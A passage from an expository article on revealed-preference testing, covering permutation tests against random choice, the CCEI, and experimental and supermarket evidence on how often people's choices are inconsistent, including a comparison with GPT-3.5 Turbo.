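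1. Write each purchase as proportions. For example, 2 apples and 4 loaves become 1/3 apples and 2/3 loaves.
2. Keep the budgets where they are, but deal the proportions out among them in a different order. Scale each new basket up or down until it costs exactly the amount spent.
3. Calculate the CCEI of the shuffled choices, and repeat this for every possible order.
4. The p-value is the share of orders, including the original one, with a CCEI at least as high as the person's own.
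5. Reject random choice at the 5 per cent level if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

If the person ignored the budgets, their proportions were equally likely to come in any order, so the actual order has at most a 5 per cent chance of being among the most consistent 5 per cent of possible orders. This limit holds exactly for any number of choices, whereas many statistical tests are reliable only in large samples.

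The apple and loaf shopper's proportions can be put in only two orders. Swapping them gives 5 apples and 2.5 loaves on the first trip, and 2.5 apples and 5 loaves on the second. Those choices are consistent, so their CCEI is 1, against 0.8 for the real ones. Both orders score at least 0.8, so the p-value is 1. A shopper who had actually bought the swapped baskets would have a p-value of 1/2, the lowest possible with two choices. With T choices there are T! orders (T × (T − 1) × … × 1) and the lowest possible p-value is 1/T!, so rejecting random choice takes at least four choices at the 5 per cent level and five at the 1 per cent level.

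Cherchye and colleagues illustrate the test in their 2021 working paper with nine choices between two goods. The choices violate GARP slightly, and their CCEI of 0.984 easily clears two of the three customary cut-offs. But 2.49 per cent of the 362,880 possible orders do at least as well, which gives a p-value of about 0.025. The test therefore rejects random choice at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level.

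The working paper also examines how often the test recognizes people who really are close to consistent. (Statisticians call this power too, but it is a different quantity from Bronars' power, so "detection rate" is clearer here.) For each combination of goods and choices, the researchers drew random budgets and simulated 100 sets of choices with a CCEI of at least 0.95. These are the shares for which the test rejected random choice at the 5 per cent level:

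| Goods | 6 choices | 8 choices | 10 choices | 14 choices | 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 8% | 44% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 7% | 49% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 22% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 45% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With two goods and six or eight choices, the test detects almost none of the people it is meant to detect, so a failure to reject provides almost no information. Stricter standards require more data. With two goods, 14 choices and a CCEI of at least 0.90, the detection rate at the 1 per cent level is only 24 per cent, and reaching 80 per cent takes 20 choices.

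### Results from giving experiments

Experiments can supply that much data cheaply. In a 2007 study, Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits asked people to divide tokens between themselves and others. The exchange rate varied, so a token might be worth more to the recipient than to the giver in one round and less in the next. This works like shopping, with money for oneself and money for another person as the two goods. One group of 76 people made 50 such choices each. In another group of 65, each person divided tokens between themselves and two others, which makes three goods.

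With 50 choices there are more than 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, so Cherchye and colleagues used a random sample of up to 10,000 for each person. The test rejected random choice for the following shares of participants:

| Significance level | Two goods | Three goods |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 94% |
| 5% | 82% | 92% |
| 1% | 72% | 83% |

If all 76 people in the first group had been choosing random proportions, the test would have rejected random choice for about one of them at the 1 per cent level. It did so for about 55. This is strong evidence that most participants were responding to the exchange rates in a way that made their choices more consistent. (On grocery purchases, the same test rejects random choice much less often.)

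However, a low p-value doesn't show that someone is close to consistent. Cherchye and colleagues count a person as an approximate utility maximizer at any efficiency level above zero, and they prove that, with enough independent choices and enough variation in prices, the test will almost certainly distinguish such a person from someone choosing at random. Given enough choices, someone with a CCEI of 0.7 could therefore get a very low p-value. A researcher needs both the p-value, which measures the strength of the evidence against random choice, and the CCEI, which measures the size of the person's worst inconsistencies.

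The test can also miss people with clear values. Someone who always divides the money equally, whatever the exchange rate, chooses the same proportions every time. Shuffling identical proportions changes nothing, so every order gets the same CCEI and the p-value is 1. The same is true of someone who always keeps everything, and of the shopper who spends everything on the good that comes first in the alphabet. Such people are at most 12 per cent of the two-good group, the share for whom the test did not reject random choice even at the 10 per cent level. But equal division is a plausible moral principle, and a test that can't distinguish it from having no preferences is a poor filter for deciding whose values to infer.

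Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. They exclude it from their theory by assuming that people always prefer more of any good, which rules out someone who wants the goods only in fixed proportions.

### What should count as random?

Becker and Bronars use random spending shares, while the permutation test uses random proportions of goods. The two methods give different answers even on the apple and loaf budgets. The budget lines cross where the basket contains equal numbers of apples and loaves. If the proportion of apples in the basket is uniform between 0 and 1, each choice lands in the risky region with probability 1/2, compared with 1/3 under random spending shares, and power rises from 1/9 to 1/4.

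This happens because someone who ignores prices when deciding how much money to spend on apples still buys fewer apples when they get more expensive, which makes their choices more consistent. That adjustment doesn't happen when someone ignores prices in deciding what to put in the basket.

The permutation test can therefore mistake one kind of random chooser for a utility maximizer. A shopper who draws spending shares uniformly violates GARP on the two budgets with probability 1/9. If the researcher swaps the proportions of the two baskets, that probability rises to 4/9. The real choices then look more consistent than the shuffled ones, although the shopper ignored prices. The guarantee of at most 5 per cent false rejections applies only to people who draw proportions, not spending shares.

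Cherchye and colleagues note that the researcher could easily shuffle spending shares instead, but that extending some of their proofs to random shares isn't straightforward. Shuffling shares would also miss a different group of consistent people. Someone who always spends 30 per cent of their budget on food and 70 per cent on everything else is maximizing a Cobb-Douglas utility function, one of the most common in economics, and shuffling their shares would change nothing.

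Even a household that counts as a random consumer may be made up of people with definite tastes. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob live together and are equally likely to do each week's shopping. Ann always buys two units of cereal and one of milk, and Bob always buys one of cereal and two of milk. The household fits the null hypothesis exactly, because its proportions are independent draws that ignore prices. Its choices look random only because the record doesn't include who went shopping.

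Another option, often called a bootstrap, is to build artificial participants by drawing each of their choices at random from the choices that real participants made. James Andreoni and John Miller used a version of this method in 2002. The method is more realistic than a uniform distribution, because few people would spend 98 per cent of their budget on bread. It usually makes the test look weaker if real choices cluster away from the risky regions. If only one participant in ten chooses in the risky region on each of the apple and loaf budgets, bootstrap power is 1 per cent instead of 11.

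Bootstrap power can also be low because participants have similar tastes. If every participant had the same consistent tastes, the artificial participants would have them too and always pass, so the measured power would be zero however demanding the budgets were. Cherchye and colleagues add that the method has, to their knowledge, no theoretical grounding, and that it measures how strict the test is but doesn't assess any individual.

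People may also be only partly random. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, models consumers who allocate only a certain fraction of their spending at random, which produces a whole curve of power instead of a single number. To see how much this can matter, take a shopper who would normally spend half their money on each good, but who allocates a fraction f of it at random. On the apple and loaf budgets, they violate GARP with probability

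[1/2 − 1/(6f)]²

when f is above 1/3, and never otherwise. At f = 1 this is the familiar 1/9. At f = 1/2 it is 1/36, or less than 3 per cent. A person can make a third of their spending decisions by rolling dice and never fail this test.

The right benchmark depends on the suspected problem. If participants may be clicking through an experiment without reading it, uniform random choice is a reasonable model of their behaviour. For pairwise judgements, which involve no budgets, the natural equivalent is flipping a coin. If participants may be following a rule of thumb that ignores prices, shuffling their own choices is better. Neither benchmark is a good model of someone who is paying attention but is systematically inconsistent.

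### Departures that follow a pattern

A shopper who treats a high price as a sign of quality, and so always buys more of the more expensive good, always fails the test on the apple and loaf budgets, because the risky region on each budget contains exactly the baskets with more of that good. A shopper who always buys more of the cheaper good, but otherwise picks quantities at random, always passes. A random chooser fails with probability 1/9. We therefore can't judge how informative a pass is from a single power figure.

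One response is to measure how close consistent choices came to a violation. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, propose several power indices, including one for people with no violations that measures the smallest change in the budgets that would create a violation. The consistent shopper from the first section bought 2 apples and 4 loaves, then 1 apple and 8 loaves. The second basket would have cost 17 at the first trip's prices, so the budgets would have to grow by 70 per cent before the choices could conflict. This shopper's pass is weak evidence because the choices were so far from a violation. It would be stronger evidence if growth of 1 per cent had been enough.

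In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) assume that the person follows a fixed rule, rational or not, instead of choosing at random. Only the budgets are random. They ask how many choices a researcher needs to detect a rule that differs from every rational rule by more than some amount ε, where the difference between two rules is the average distance between the bundles they select.

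The argument depends on smoothness. The person's purchases may not jump when prices or income change slightly, and a number L limits how fast they can change. With enough observations, any smooth rule that fits all of them must be close to the person's true rule on budgets the researcher hasn't observed, too. If the true rule is more than ε away from every rational rule, then no rational rule can fit the data, and the test rejects. For ℓ goods, the number of observations that guarantees this with probability at least 1 − δ is at most of the order of

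(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)].

This grows very quickly as ε shrinks. With four goods, halving ε multiplies the main term by about 2⁷ = 128, even ignoring the logarithm. But the formula covers the worst case, and typical cases seem to be much easier. Gauthier and colleagues also simulated consumers choosing among four goods, whose demand departs from utility maximization by a controlled amount, and looked for the smallest sample needed to detect 90 per cent of them. Their estimates imply that halving the departure raises the required sample by only about 37 per cent.

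The simulations also show that power depends heavily on the theory being tested. Detecting small departures required large samples when the test was for utility maximization in general, but only modest samples when it was for expected utility, which restricts choices much more. A researcher with only a few dozen choices per person may therefore learn more by testing a narrow theory, if there is some reason to believe it.

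This approach has limited practical value for now. Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems mainly as existence results, since applying them requires knowing L and the distribution that the prices came from. Their simulated prices also varied more than real prices usually do, which made inconsistency easier to detect. Still, their question is the more useful one for value inference. Someone who fits a utility function to a person's choices needs to know how wrong that function could be on new budgets, and can't learn this just by ruling out random choice.

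### Testing a population instead of a person

Other statistical tests start from the opposite null hypothesis, that people are rational. In 1985 Hal Varian, and separately Larry Epstein and Adonis Yatchew, tested whether the data could have come from a perfectly rational consumer whose purchase quantities were recorded with random errors. The researcher has to know or guess how large the errors are, as in the money pump test that assumes errors in prices.

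Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, apply this null hypothesis to whole populations. Many surveys interview different households each year, so each household is seen on only one budget and its choices can't be checked for consistency. Kitamura and Stoye instead test whether a population of rational consumers, with any mix of tastes, could have produced the pattern of purchases in each year.

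On the apple and loaf budgets, no rational person chooses in the risky region on both trips. So if everyone in the population is rational, the share who choose there on the first trip (a) and the share who choose there on the second (b) must satisfy a + b ≤ 1.

A population of Becker's random consumers meets this condition easily, since a and b are both 1/3. It looks the same as a population of people who could all be consistent, where a third have tastes that put them in the risky region only on the first trip, a third only on the second, and a third on neither. Following individuals across both trips would reveal the difference, because one in nine of the random consumers would contradict themselves. But if each person appears only once, even an unlimited sample on these two budgets can't distinguish people with varied but stable values from people who choose at random.

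## How often do people choose inconsistently in experiments?

The best-known estimate comes from *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), an online experiment with 1,182 adults from the CentERpanel, a survey panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants saw a budget line and chose a position on it, which set how many points went into each of two accounts. At the end, the computer drew one round and one account, each with equal probability, and paid €0.25 for every point in that account. If the round drawn had 40 points in one account and 30 in the other, the participant would get either €10 or €7.50. The computer drew the budget lines at random, and they crossed often enough that every simulated random chooser violated GARP.

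The average CCEI was 0.881. Of the 1,182 participants, 534 (45.2 per cent) scored above 0.95, and 269 (22.8 per cent) had no GARP violations, so roughly 77 per cent violated GARP at least once. The smallest slips of the mouse can't explain these violations, because the researchers treated two choices as identical if they were within one point of each other.

The choices of most people who failed were still far from random. Random choosers scored 0.659 on average on the same kind of budgets, and only about 5 per cent of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the participants.

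### Age, education and wealth

Participants under 35 averaged 0.920, and those aged 65 or over averaged 0.843. Choi and colleagues found that this gap of 7.7 percentage points shrank to 5.1 after they adjusted for sex, education, income, occupation and household composition. After the same kind of adjustment, people in the highest income group scored 3.3 points above those in the lowest, people with the most education scored 2.6 points above those with the least, and men scored 2.4 points above women.

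These gaps are small compared with the differences within each group. In the regression in *Decisionmaking Quality* (Silverman 2015), all of these characteristics together explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. You can't accurately predict someone's consistency from knowing that they are 70 and left school early.

Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, those whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher also had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. The association changed little when Choi and colleagues also controlled for past income and attitudes to risk. They interpret it as evidence that the experiment measures a general ability to make good decisions, since wealth depends on many choices about saving, borrowing and investing.

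The estimate is imprecise, though. The main comparison uses 517 households, and its margin of error runs from about 3 to 33 per cent more wealth. The result is also a correlation, and people who take care over an online task for a few euros may take care over their bills too, even if their values are no more stable than other people's.

### Snacks, gifts and gambles

Other experiments have produced pass rates from zero to above 90 per cent. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) gave 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 economics undergraduates 11 menus, each listing three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice. Participants circled their favourite on each menu, could revise their answers, and took home their choice from one menu. No violations were found for 26 per cent of the seven-year-olds, 62 per cent of the eleven-year-olds and 65 per cent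 of the undergraduates. Artificial participants built with the bootstrap method passed 2 per cent of the time.

Harbaugh and colleagues first tried to use economics faculty and graduate students as the adult comparison group. These participants knew the theory and said afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations of it than about getting the snacks they wanted. Most picked all crisps or all juice because they knew this would keep their choices consistent. A person can therefore get a high consistency score by hiding their tastes.

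The same article summarizes two earlier student experiments. In 1997 Reinhard Sippel reported that 24 of 42 students violated GARP when choosing among eight consumption goods on ten budgets. James Andreoni and John Miller asked 142 students to divide money between themselves and another person on eight budgets, and only 9 per cent had any violations. *For Love or Reward?* reports similarly high pass rates in another giving experiment, with 91 per cent passing when they divided money with a parent and 89 per cent with a stranger.

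Participants in two newer experiments faced harder tests. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a language model with 347 people from a representative US sample. The people made 25 choices in each of four domains: risky accounts, money now or in a month, money for themselves or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) had 168 students at two Californian universities divide tokens among three risky accounts 50 times.

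| Experiment | Participants | Choices each | No violations | CCEI above 0.95 | Mean CCEI | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, Dutch panel (Choi and colleagues) | 1,182 adults | 25 | 23% | 45% | 0.881 | 100% |
| Risk, Berkeley, 2007 | 93 students and staff | 50 | 17% | 65% | 0.954 | – |
| Risk, three accounts (Dembo and colleagues) | 168 students | 50 | 16% | 63% | 0.968 (median) | – |
| Snacks (Harbaugh and colleagues) | 31 seven-year-olds | 11 | 26% | – | 0.93 | 98% |
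| Snacks, same study | 42 eleven-year-olds | 11 | 62% | – | 0.96 | 98% |
| Snacks, same study | 55 undergraduates | 11 | 65% | – | 0.94 | 98% |
| Eight goods (Sippel) | 42 students | 10 | 43% | – | – | – |
| Giving (Andreoni and Miller) | 142 students | 8 | 91% | – | – | – |
| Four domains (Chen and colleagues) | 347 US adults, in three versions | 25 per domain | – | – | 0.963 to 0.985 | 99.9% |

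(The averages in the last row are for the standard version of the experiment.)

### Why the rates differ

The number of choices matters most for exact pass rates. Eight choices form 28 pairs that could conflict, 25 form 300, and 50 form 1,225. If each pair had a 0.3 per cent chance of conflicting, independently of the others, 92 per cent of people would pass with eight choices, 41 per cent with 25, and 3 per cent with 50. Real pass rates don't fall quite so steeply between 25 and 50 choices, probably because some people follow a simple rule and rarely contradict themselves.

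The CCEI also falls as choices accumulate, but more slowly. Dembo and colleagues took random halves of each student's 50 choices and recalculated a stricter version of the index. The average was 0.875 for all 50 choices and 0.908 for the halves. Subjects will therefore appear slightly more consistent in a study with 25 choices than in one with 50, other things being equal.

Average consistency scores are hard to compare across studies because the studies usually differ in several ways. The Berkeley participants of 2007 faced twice as many budgets as the Dutch panel and still averaged 0.954, against the panel's 0.881. They were students and staff at a selective university, and they chose in a laboratory, with fewer distractions than people have at home. Either difference might explain their higher scores, but we can't tell which from these two studies. Seven-year-olds choosing snacks also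 scored higher on average than Dutch adults choosing between risky accounts. This doesn't show that children are more rational, because the children made fewer choices, chose among familiar goods, and could change their answers.

An easy test can't fully explain the children's scores. Uniform random choosers averaged 0.648 on the snack menus, close to the 0.659 on the Dutch budgets. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, a study of doctors' giving, random choosers averaged 0.60. Experimenters can keep these figures low because they choose the budgets. Adena, Huck and Rasul (2025), in *Testing consumer theory*, cite this control as an advantage of their field experiment on charitable giving over household purchase records.

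Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of the same task and found that the interface affected how consistently they chose. The standard version showed how many units of a good one point would buy, while another showed how many points one unit cost. People who saw the second version had lower consistency scores for choices about risk and delayed payments, even though the budgets were the same. Scores for these choices also fell when people had to pick from 11 listed options instead of choosing any point on the budget line. A stable ranking of the outcomes can't depend on how the screen expresses a price, so some of the inconsistency must come from difficulty with the task.

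The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was even more sensitive to the wording. In the standard version, it was more consistent than people in all four domains, with average scores above 0.99. When the prices appeared the other way round, its average for dividing money with a stranger dropped from 0.997 to 0.698. Its near-perfect consistency in one format therefore did not show that a stable ranking lay behind its choices.

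Low stakes probably contribute too. A Dutch participant who wasted 12 per cent of a €10 payment would lose €1.20, but only if the computer drew that round, so the average loss would be about 5 cents. Avoiding that loss may not be worth careful thought, and a careless choice is weak evidence about how the same person would choose a mortgage. But a mortgage is also harder to understand than a line on a screen, and larger stakes don't make it easier.

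Giving experiments have high pass rates partly because they use few budgets. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that people may also have clearer preferences about sharing than about familiar goods. Some people may also follow a simple rule, such as always splitting the money equally, which lets them pass however many budgets they face.

Recording errors can also change the results. In 1973 Raymond Battalio and co-authors published a study of women in a psychiatric hospital who bought goods from an on-site shop, where the researchers changed the prices by large amounts. Between 5 and 50 per cent of the women violated revealed preference, depending on how the researchers allowed for these errors.

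### Asking for more than some utility function

The shopper who spends everything on the good that comes first in the alphabet passes GARP. A participant in the Dutch experiment who put every point in the same account in all 25 rounds would pass too. The two accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever that account was the more expensive one, the participant could have had the same chance of a larger payment by putting everything in the other. Twenty-nine participants did put all their points in the same account in almost every round.

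Choi and colleagues tested for this by adding a mirror image of each choice. If someone chose 40 points in account A and 20 in B at certain prices, the researchers added an imaginary choice of 20 in A and 40 in B with the prices swapped. A person who cares only about the money and its probabilities should be equally happy with both. With the mirror images included, the average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733, the share above 0.95 fell from 45.2 to 21.2 per cent, and only 24 people had no violations. Doubling the number of choices would lower the scores somewhat anyway, but much of the drop probably occurred because some people did not treat the two accounts alike.

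The mirror-image test checks for first-order stochastic dominance, the principle that people should not pick a gamble when another is better whatever their attitude to risk. When the accounts are equally likely to pay out, this principle implies that a person should never put fewer tokens in a cheaper account than in a more expensive one. Expected utility theory requires both dominance and the independence axiom, under which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not reverse a person's preference between them. Maurice Allais devised a counterexample to independence in 1953, and many later theories of risk drop that axiom but keep dominance.

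Dembo and colleagues calculated a separate CCEI for each theory, so the scores are directly comparable.

| What the choices must fit | Students scoring above 0.95 | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Some increasing utility function | 63.1% | 0.968 |
| A utility function that respects dominance | 28.0% | 0.898 |
| Expected utility | 16.1% | 0.874 |

About three quarters of the students who came close to maximizing some utility function did not come equally close to maximizing expected utility. None of the 168 satisfied dominance exactly, so none maximized expected utility exactly, although 27 passed GARP.

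For 85 per cent of the students, the distance from perfect consistency to dominance was larger than the further distance from dominance to expected utility, which adds independence. Theories that relax only independence can therefore improve the fit very little for most of them. A stable but intransitive preference would not produce these choices either, because every student who violated GARP made at least one pair of choices that directly conflicted.

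The three accounts made this a meaningful test of expected utility. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who respected dominance perfectly but otherwise chose at random. With two accounts, more than 80 per cent of these simulated people scored above 0.9 for expected utility, so a high score would have been weak evidence that someone followed it. With three accounts, just over 20 per cent scored that high.

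A person can violate dominance without making a mistake in reasoning if they hold an unusual belief. Someone who suspects that the third account is luckier could sensibly buy more of it at a higher price. The experimenters told the students that the accounts were equally likely, so this belief would be wrong, but some students could still have held it.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, asked students in California and members of a US survey panel to make 20 choices between accounts whose payments depended on a simulated share price, without telling them the probabilities. The students also made choices about the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. Most participants satisfied GARP, but the vast majority violated subjective expected utility theory, which allows each person any probabilities they like as long as they use the same ones throughout.

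Their failures followed a pattern. Most people bought less of an account when its price rose, as the theory predicts, but they responded too weakly to fit it. A more flexible theory, in which people who are unsure of the probabilities plan for the worst of several possibilities, fit only one more person in the sample.

These stricter tests are often more relevant to value inference than GARP, because inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people maximize expected reward, which is a form of expected utility. If a person's choices satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them, but it may not have that form.

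### Choices that belong together

The experiments on risk, giving and snacks pay participants for only one of their choices, drawn at random, so they don't need to consider how their choices combine. In ordinary life, the results do combine. A person's pension and savings account both affect how much money they will have at 70, so it makes little sense to balance the risks in each one separately. Economists call it narrow bracketing when people decide each part of a problem separately, and broad bracketing when they consider the whole.

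Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, designed a test that can detect both. One of their rounds had two parts. In the first, participants divided 10 tokens between asset A, which paid $1 per token, and asset B, which paid $1.20. In the second, they divided 16 tokens between another A and B, which each paid $1 per token. A die roll determined whether the A assets or the B assets paid out, and the payouts from the two parts were added together.

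Suppose someone splits the tokens evenly in each part. They get $13 if side A wins and $14 if side B wins. If they had put all 10 tokens from the first part into B and 13 of the 16 from the second part into A, they would have got $13 if A won and $15 if B won. The even split therefore earns a dollar less if B wins, with no gain if A wins, even though it looks sensible in each part.

Nearly everyone made some mistake of this kind. In the risk experiment, only 8 of the 99 people came within one token of avoiding it in both two-part rounds. In a parallel experiment, where participants divided money between two strangers, 12 of 102 did.

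Ellis and Freeman repeated some parts alone or alongside different ones to find out whether people were bracketing narrowly or choosing carelessly. A narrow bracketer should choose the same way each time. Allowing for small errors, between 40 and 43 per cent of participants passed the full test of narrow bracketing in each of three experiments, including one with imaginary apples and oranges and a fixed formula for payment. No more than 15 per cent passed the test of broad bracketing, and the rest passed neither. Random choosers would almost never have passed either test. After adjusting for how much behaviour each theory allows, Ellis and Freeman concluded that narrow bracketing best described 73 per cent of participants.

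Some people choose inconsistently even when real money is at stake. In a classic question by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 73 per cent of people chose a pair of gambles that was worse than another available pair, but everyone chose correctly when shown the combined odds. As Ellis and Freeman report, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker later asked the question with real payoffs, and 28 per cent of participants still chose the worse pair. The share was higher when the choices were hypothetical.

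An observer can therefore find the same person consistent or inconsistent depending on what counts as a single choice. Narrow bracketers, who decide each part separately, may satisfy GARP within each part but violate it when the observer adds the parts together. A utility function fitted to the totals may then imply that these people wanted less money, when they just hadn't added the parts together.

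### Exact failure and near-consistency

The share of people who violate GARP ranges from 9 per cent in Andreoni and Miller's experiment to 100 per cent in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, where the median participant had 59 violations. But that participant's CCEI was about 0.964, and each of 25,000 simulated random choosers had at least 2,216 violations. Violating GARP at least once is normal when people make dozens of choices, and we can infer little from it about how stable their preferences are.

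Average scores vary much less than pass rates. In the earlier studies that Chen and colleagues collected, the average CCEI ranges from 0.81 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.918. In the large risk experiments, between 45 and 65 per cent of participants score above 0.95. By this standard, many people's choices in a simple, well-explained task come close to fitting a utility function.

Some people scored far below the averages, however. According to Silverman, a quarter of the Dutch panel scored 0.808 or less, and a tenth scored 0.676 or less, which is barely above the average for random choice.

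## How often do real purchases violate consistency?

In an experiment, the researcher sets the budget lines and knows exactly what each person turned down. Supermarket records list only barcodes, prices and dates, so researchers have to construct the bundles and budgets themselves, and their decisions can change how consistent a household appears.

The best-known records are the Stanford Basket data, which cover 494 households shopping at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern US city from June 1991 to June 1993. The households made 103,345 purchases of 4,082 different items, such as coffee, cereal, eggs and ice cream. Echenique and colleagues used the data to try out the money pump index. To their knowledge, they were the first to test the revealed preference axioms on scanner data.

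### Turning receipts into bundles

To test GARP, a researcher needs a price for every good in every period to calculate what each basket would have cost on every other date. Echenique and colleagues therefore merged all the sizes and varieties of a brand into one good, added up each household's purchases over four weeks, and dropped any brand that lacked a price in some period. This left 26 bundles per household and removed 12.5 per cent of the purchases. Cherchye and colleagues closely followed the same steps and had 430 goods.

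Adding up purchases over time can hide contradictions. If the apple and loaf shopper makes both trips in the same month, the monthly bundle is 6 apples and 6 loaves, at an average price of about 1.67 each. A violation requires at least two bundles, so this one disappears.

Merging goods can also create apparent violations. Suppose premium coffee and premium tea always cost 3 a packet, and the cheap versions always cost 1. One month a household buys two packets of premium coffee and one of cheap tea, for 7. The next month it buys one packet of cheap coffee and two of premium tea, also for 7. These choices can't violate GARP, because no price changed. But if a researcher merges the brands and averages the prices paid, coffee seems to fall from 3 to 1 while tea rises from 1 to 3. At those averages, each month's basket would have cost only 5 in the other month, so the household appears to violate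 GARP, with a CCEI of 5/7, or about 0.71.

Coupons make the prices uncertain. About 86 per cent of the Stanford Basket purchases were made at the shelf price, and coupons account for most of the rest. The records include a coupon only if the household used it, so nobody knows what discounts the household could have had on goods it didn't buy. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices throughout and treated coupons as measurement error.

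Groceries are also only part of what a household buys. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) explains that if the price or quantity of even one good is missing from every observation, there are always values that would make the household pass the consistency test. Researchers get around this by assuming that food is separable, meaning that a household's preferences among foods don't depend on what else it consumes. A violation then shows that either the household is inconsistent or the assumption is wrong.

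For example, suppose the apple and loaf shopper also visited another shop, where peanut butter always costs 1 and pastry always costs 4. They bought peanut butter with the loaves on the first trip and pastry with the apples on the second. The first trip now cost 11 in total. The second trip's full basket would have cost 12 that day, which the shopper couldn't have afforded, so the choices are consistent after all.

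### The Stanford Basket results

Echenique and colleagues found that 395 of the 494 households (80 per cent) had at least one pair of bundles in direct conflict. Searching for cycles of three and four bundles added only one household. Cherchye and colleagues did not limit cycle length and found violations in 416 households (84.2 per cent). Since longer cycles added so little in the original search, the difference probably comes mostly from small variations in how the two teams prepared the data.

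Most of the violations were small. The average CCEI was 0.95, and half the households scored above 0.97, though the lowest scored 0.43. The typical money pump was about 6 per cent of spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. The Dutch adults who chose between risky accounts averaged 0.881 on the CCEI, so these households look more consistent by that measure.

But the Dutch budgets crossed often, so random choosers scored only 0.659 on them. Cherchye and colleagues assessed how impressive the grocery scores are with their permutation test, which compares each household's CCEI with the scores it would get if its own baskets were shuffled across its budgets. They ran the test for utility maximization in general and for a narrower theory, quasi-linear utility, in which an extra dollar left over for other things is always worth the same.

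| Significance level | Random choice rejected: any increasing utility | Random choice rejected: quasi-linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 49% |
| 5% | 30% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 24% |

At the 1 per cent level, the test rejected random choice for about 49 of the 494 households. It would have done so for only about 5 if all of them had been choosing random proportions, so some households clearly weren't choosing at random. The results at the 10 per cent level imply that at least a third weren't. For the other households, a CCEI of 0.95 or more may reflect little except undemanding budgets. In the giving experiments, the same test rejected random choice for 72 to 83 per cent of participants at the 1 per cent level.

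The test did better in simulations, where it detected nearly all approximately consistent consumers once they had 20 choices. But the simulated price of a good could be ten times higher on one budget than on another. Supermarket prices rarely move that much, so 26 real bundles contain much less information than 26 simulated ones.

The size of a score can also be misleading. The median CCEI was only 0.84 for the quasi-linear theory, compared with 0.97 for utility maximization in general. Yet the quasi-linear result was stronger evidence against random choice, because the narrower theory is much harder to satisfy by choosing at random.

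Oddly, real households in these data look far less consistent than random ones under Bronars' method, which uses random spending shares as the benchmark. Echenique and colleagues simulated 494 random households 100 times, and on average only three or four of the 494 violated GARP. About 20 per cent of real households passed, compared with about 99 per cent of random ones, so predictive success, the difference between the two rates, was roughly −0.8.

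This is probably because the simulated shoppers spread their money over hundreds of brands. With so many random shares, the variation averages out, and the shopper responds to prices almost like someone who spends a fixed share of their budget on each brand, which is a consistent way to shop. Real households buy a few brands at a time and switch between them. Shuffling a household's own baskets avoids this problem because the shuffled baskets contain as few brands as the real ones.

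### Households in Denver

In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, Dean and Martin (2011) studied 977 Denver-area households that recorded their packaged food and drink purchases from all kinds of shops for two years. They sorted 11,517 products into three goods (beverages, meals and snacks) and added up purchases by month, which gave 24 bundles per household. They assumed that everyone faced the same prices. Calculating separate prices for each household would have meant discarding almost 85 per cent of the sample, because most households skipped at least one category in some month.

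With these choices, 31 per cent of households satisfied GARP, compared with about 10 per cent of random choosers, so predictive success was about 0.21. The minimum cost of removing a household's violations averaged 0.16 per cent of its spending and never exceeded 2.68 per cent. The average for random choosers was also small, at 0.45 per cent. On average, a household was at least as consistent as 73 per cent of the random choosers who faced its budgets. Dean and Martin conclude that the households were only moderately more rational than random choice.

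The number of categories can reverse this comparison. When Dean and Martin used 38 categories instead of three, the average cost for real households hardly changed, at 0.18 per cent, but for random choosers it fell to 0.01 per cent. As in the Stanford Basket data, the random choosers looked more rational than the real households. The average household bought from only about eight of the 38 categories in a month, whereas uniform random choosers bought from nearly all of them. When Dean and Martin drew the random choosers' spending shares from those of real households, the real households again looked more rational.

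The method of averaging prices mattered too. Two of the price indices reweight products every month according to what people bought, and their inconsistency scores were about twice as high as those from two indices with more stable weights. Part of the measured inconsistency may therefore be a milder version of the coffee and tea problem.

These technical choices can also affect conclusions about which people are more consistent. In the Stanford Basket data, older, poorer and less educated households had larger money pumps. Dean and Martin also found that raw scores were related to income, but the relationship disappeared once they compared each household with random choosers on the same budgets. They found no relationship with education. Households under 40 were still somewhat more consistent than middle-aged ones after the adjustment, which fits the Dutch experiment.

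### Can the violations be explained away?

A household that fails GARP may still have stable values. Errors in the recorded prices are the easiest explanation to test, and Echenique and colleagues did so using coupon discounts, which had a standard deviation of about 1.1 cents per unit. They asked whether price errors of that size could make consistent households appear to have the money pumps they observed. At the 5 per cent level, they couldn't rule this out for any of the violations. To rule it out for even 5 per cent of them, they had to assume errors only a fifth as large.

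This is reasonable evidence that small price errors could matter a lot, but not strong evidence that the households were rational, since the test assumes they were and rarely rejects that assumption. On the same records, one test can't reject rationality for any household, while another can't reject random choice for 60 per cent of them, even at the lenient 10 per cent level. For most households, the data are too uninformative to show whether they chose rationally.

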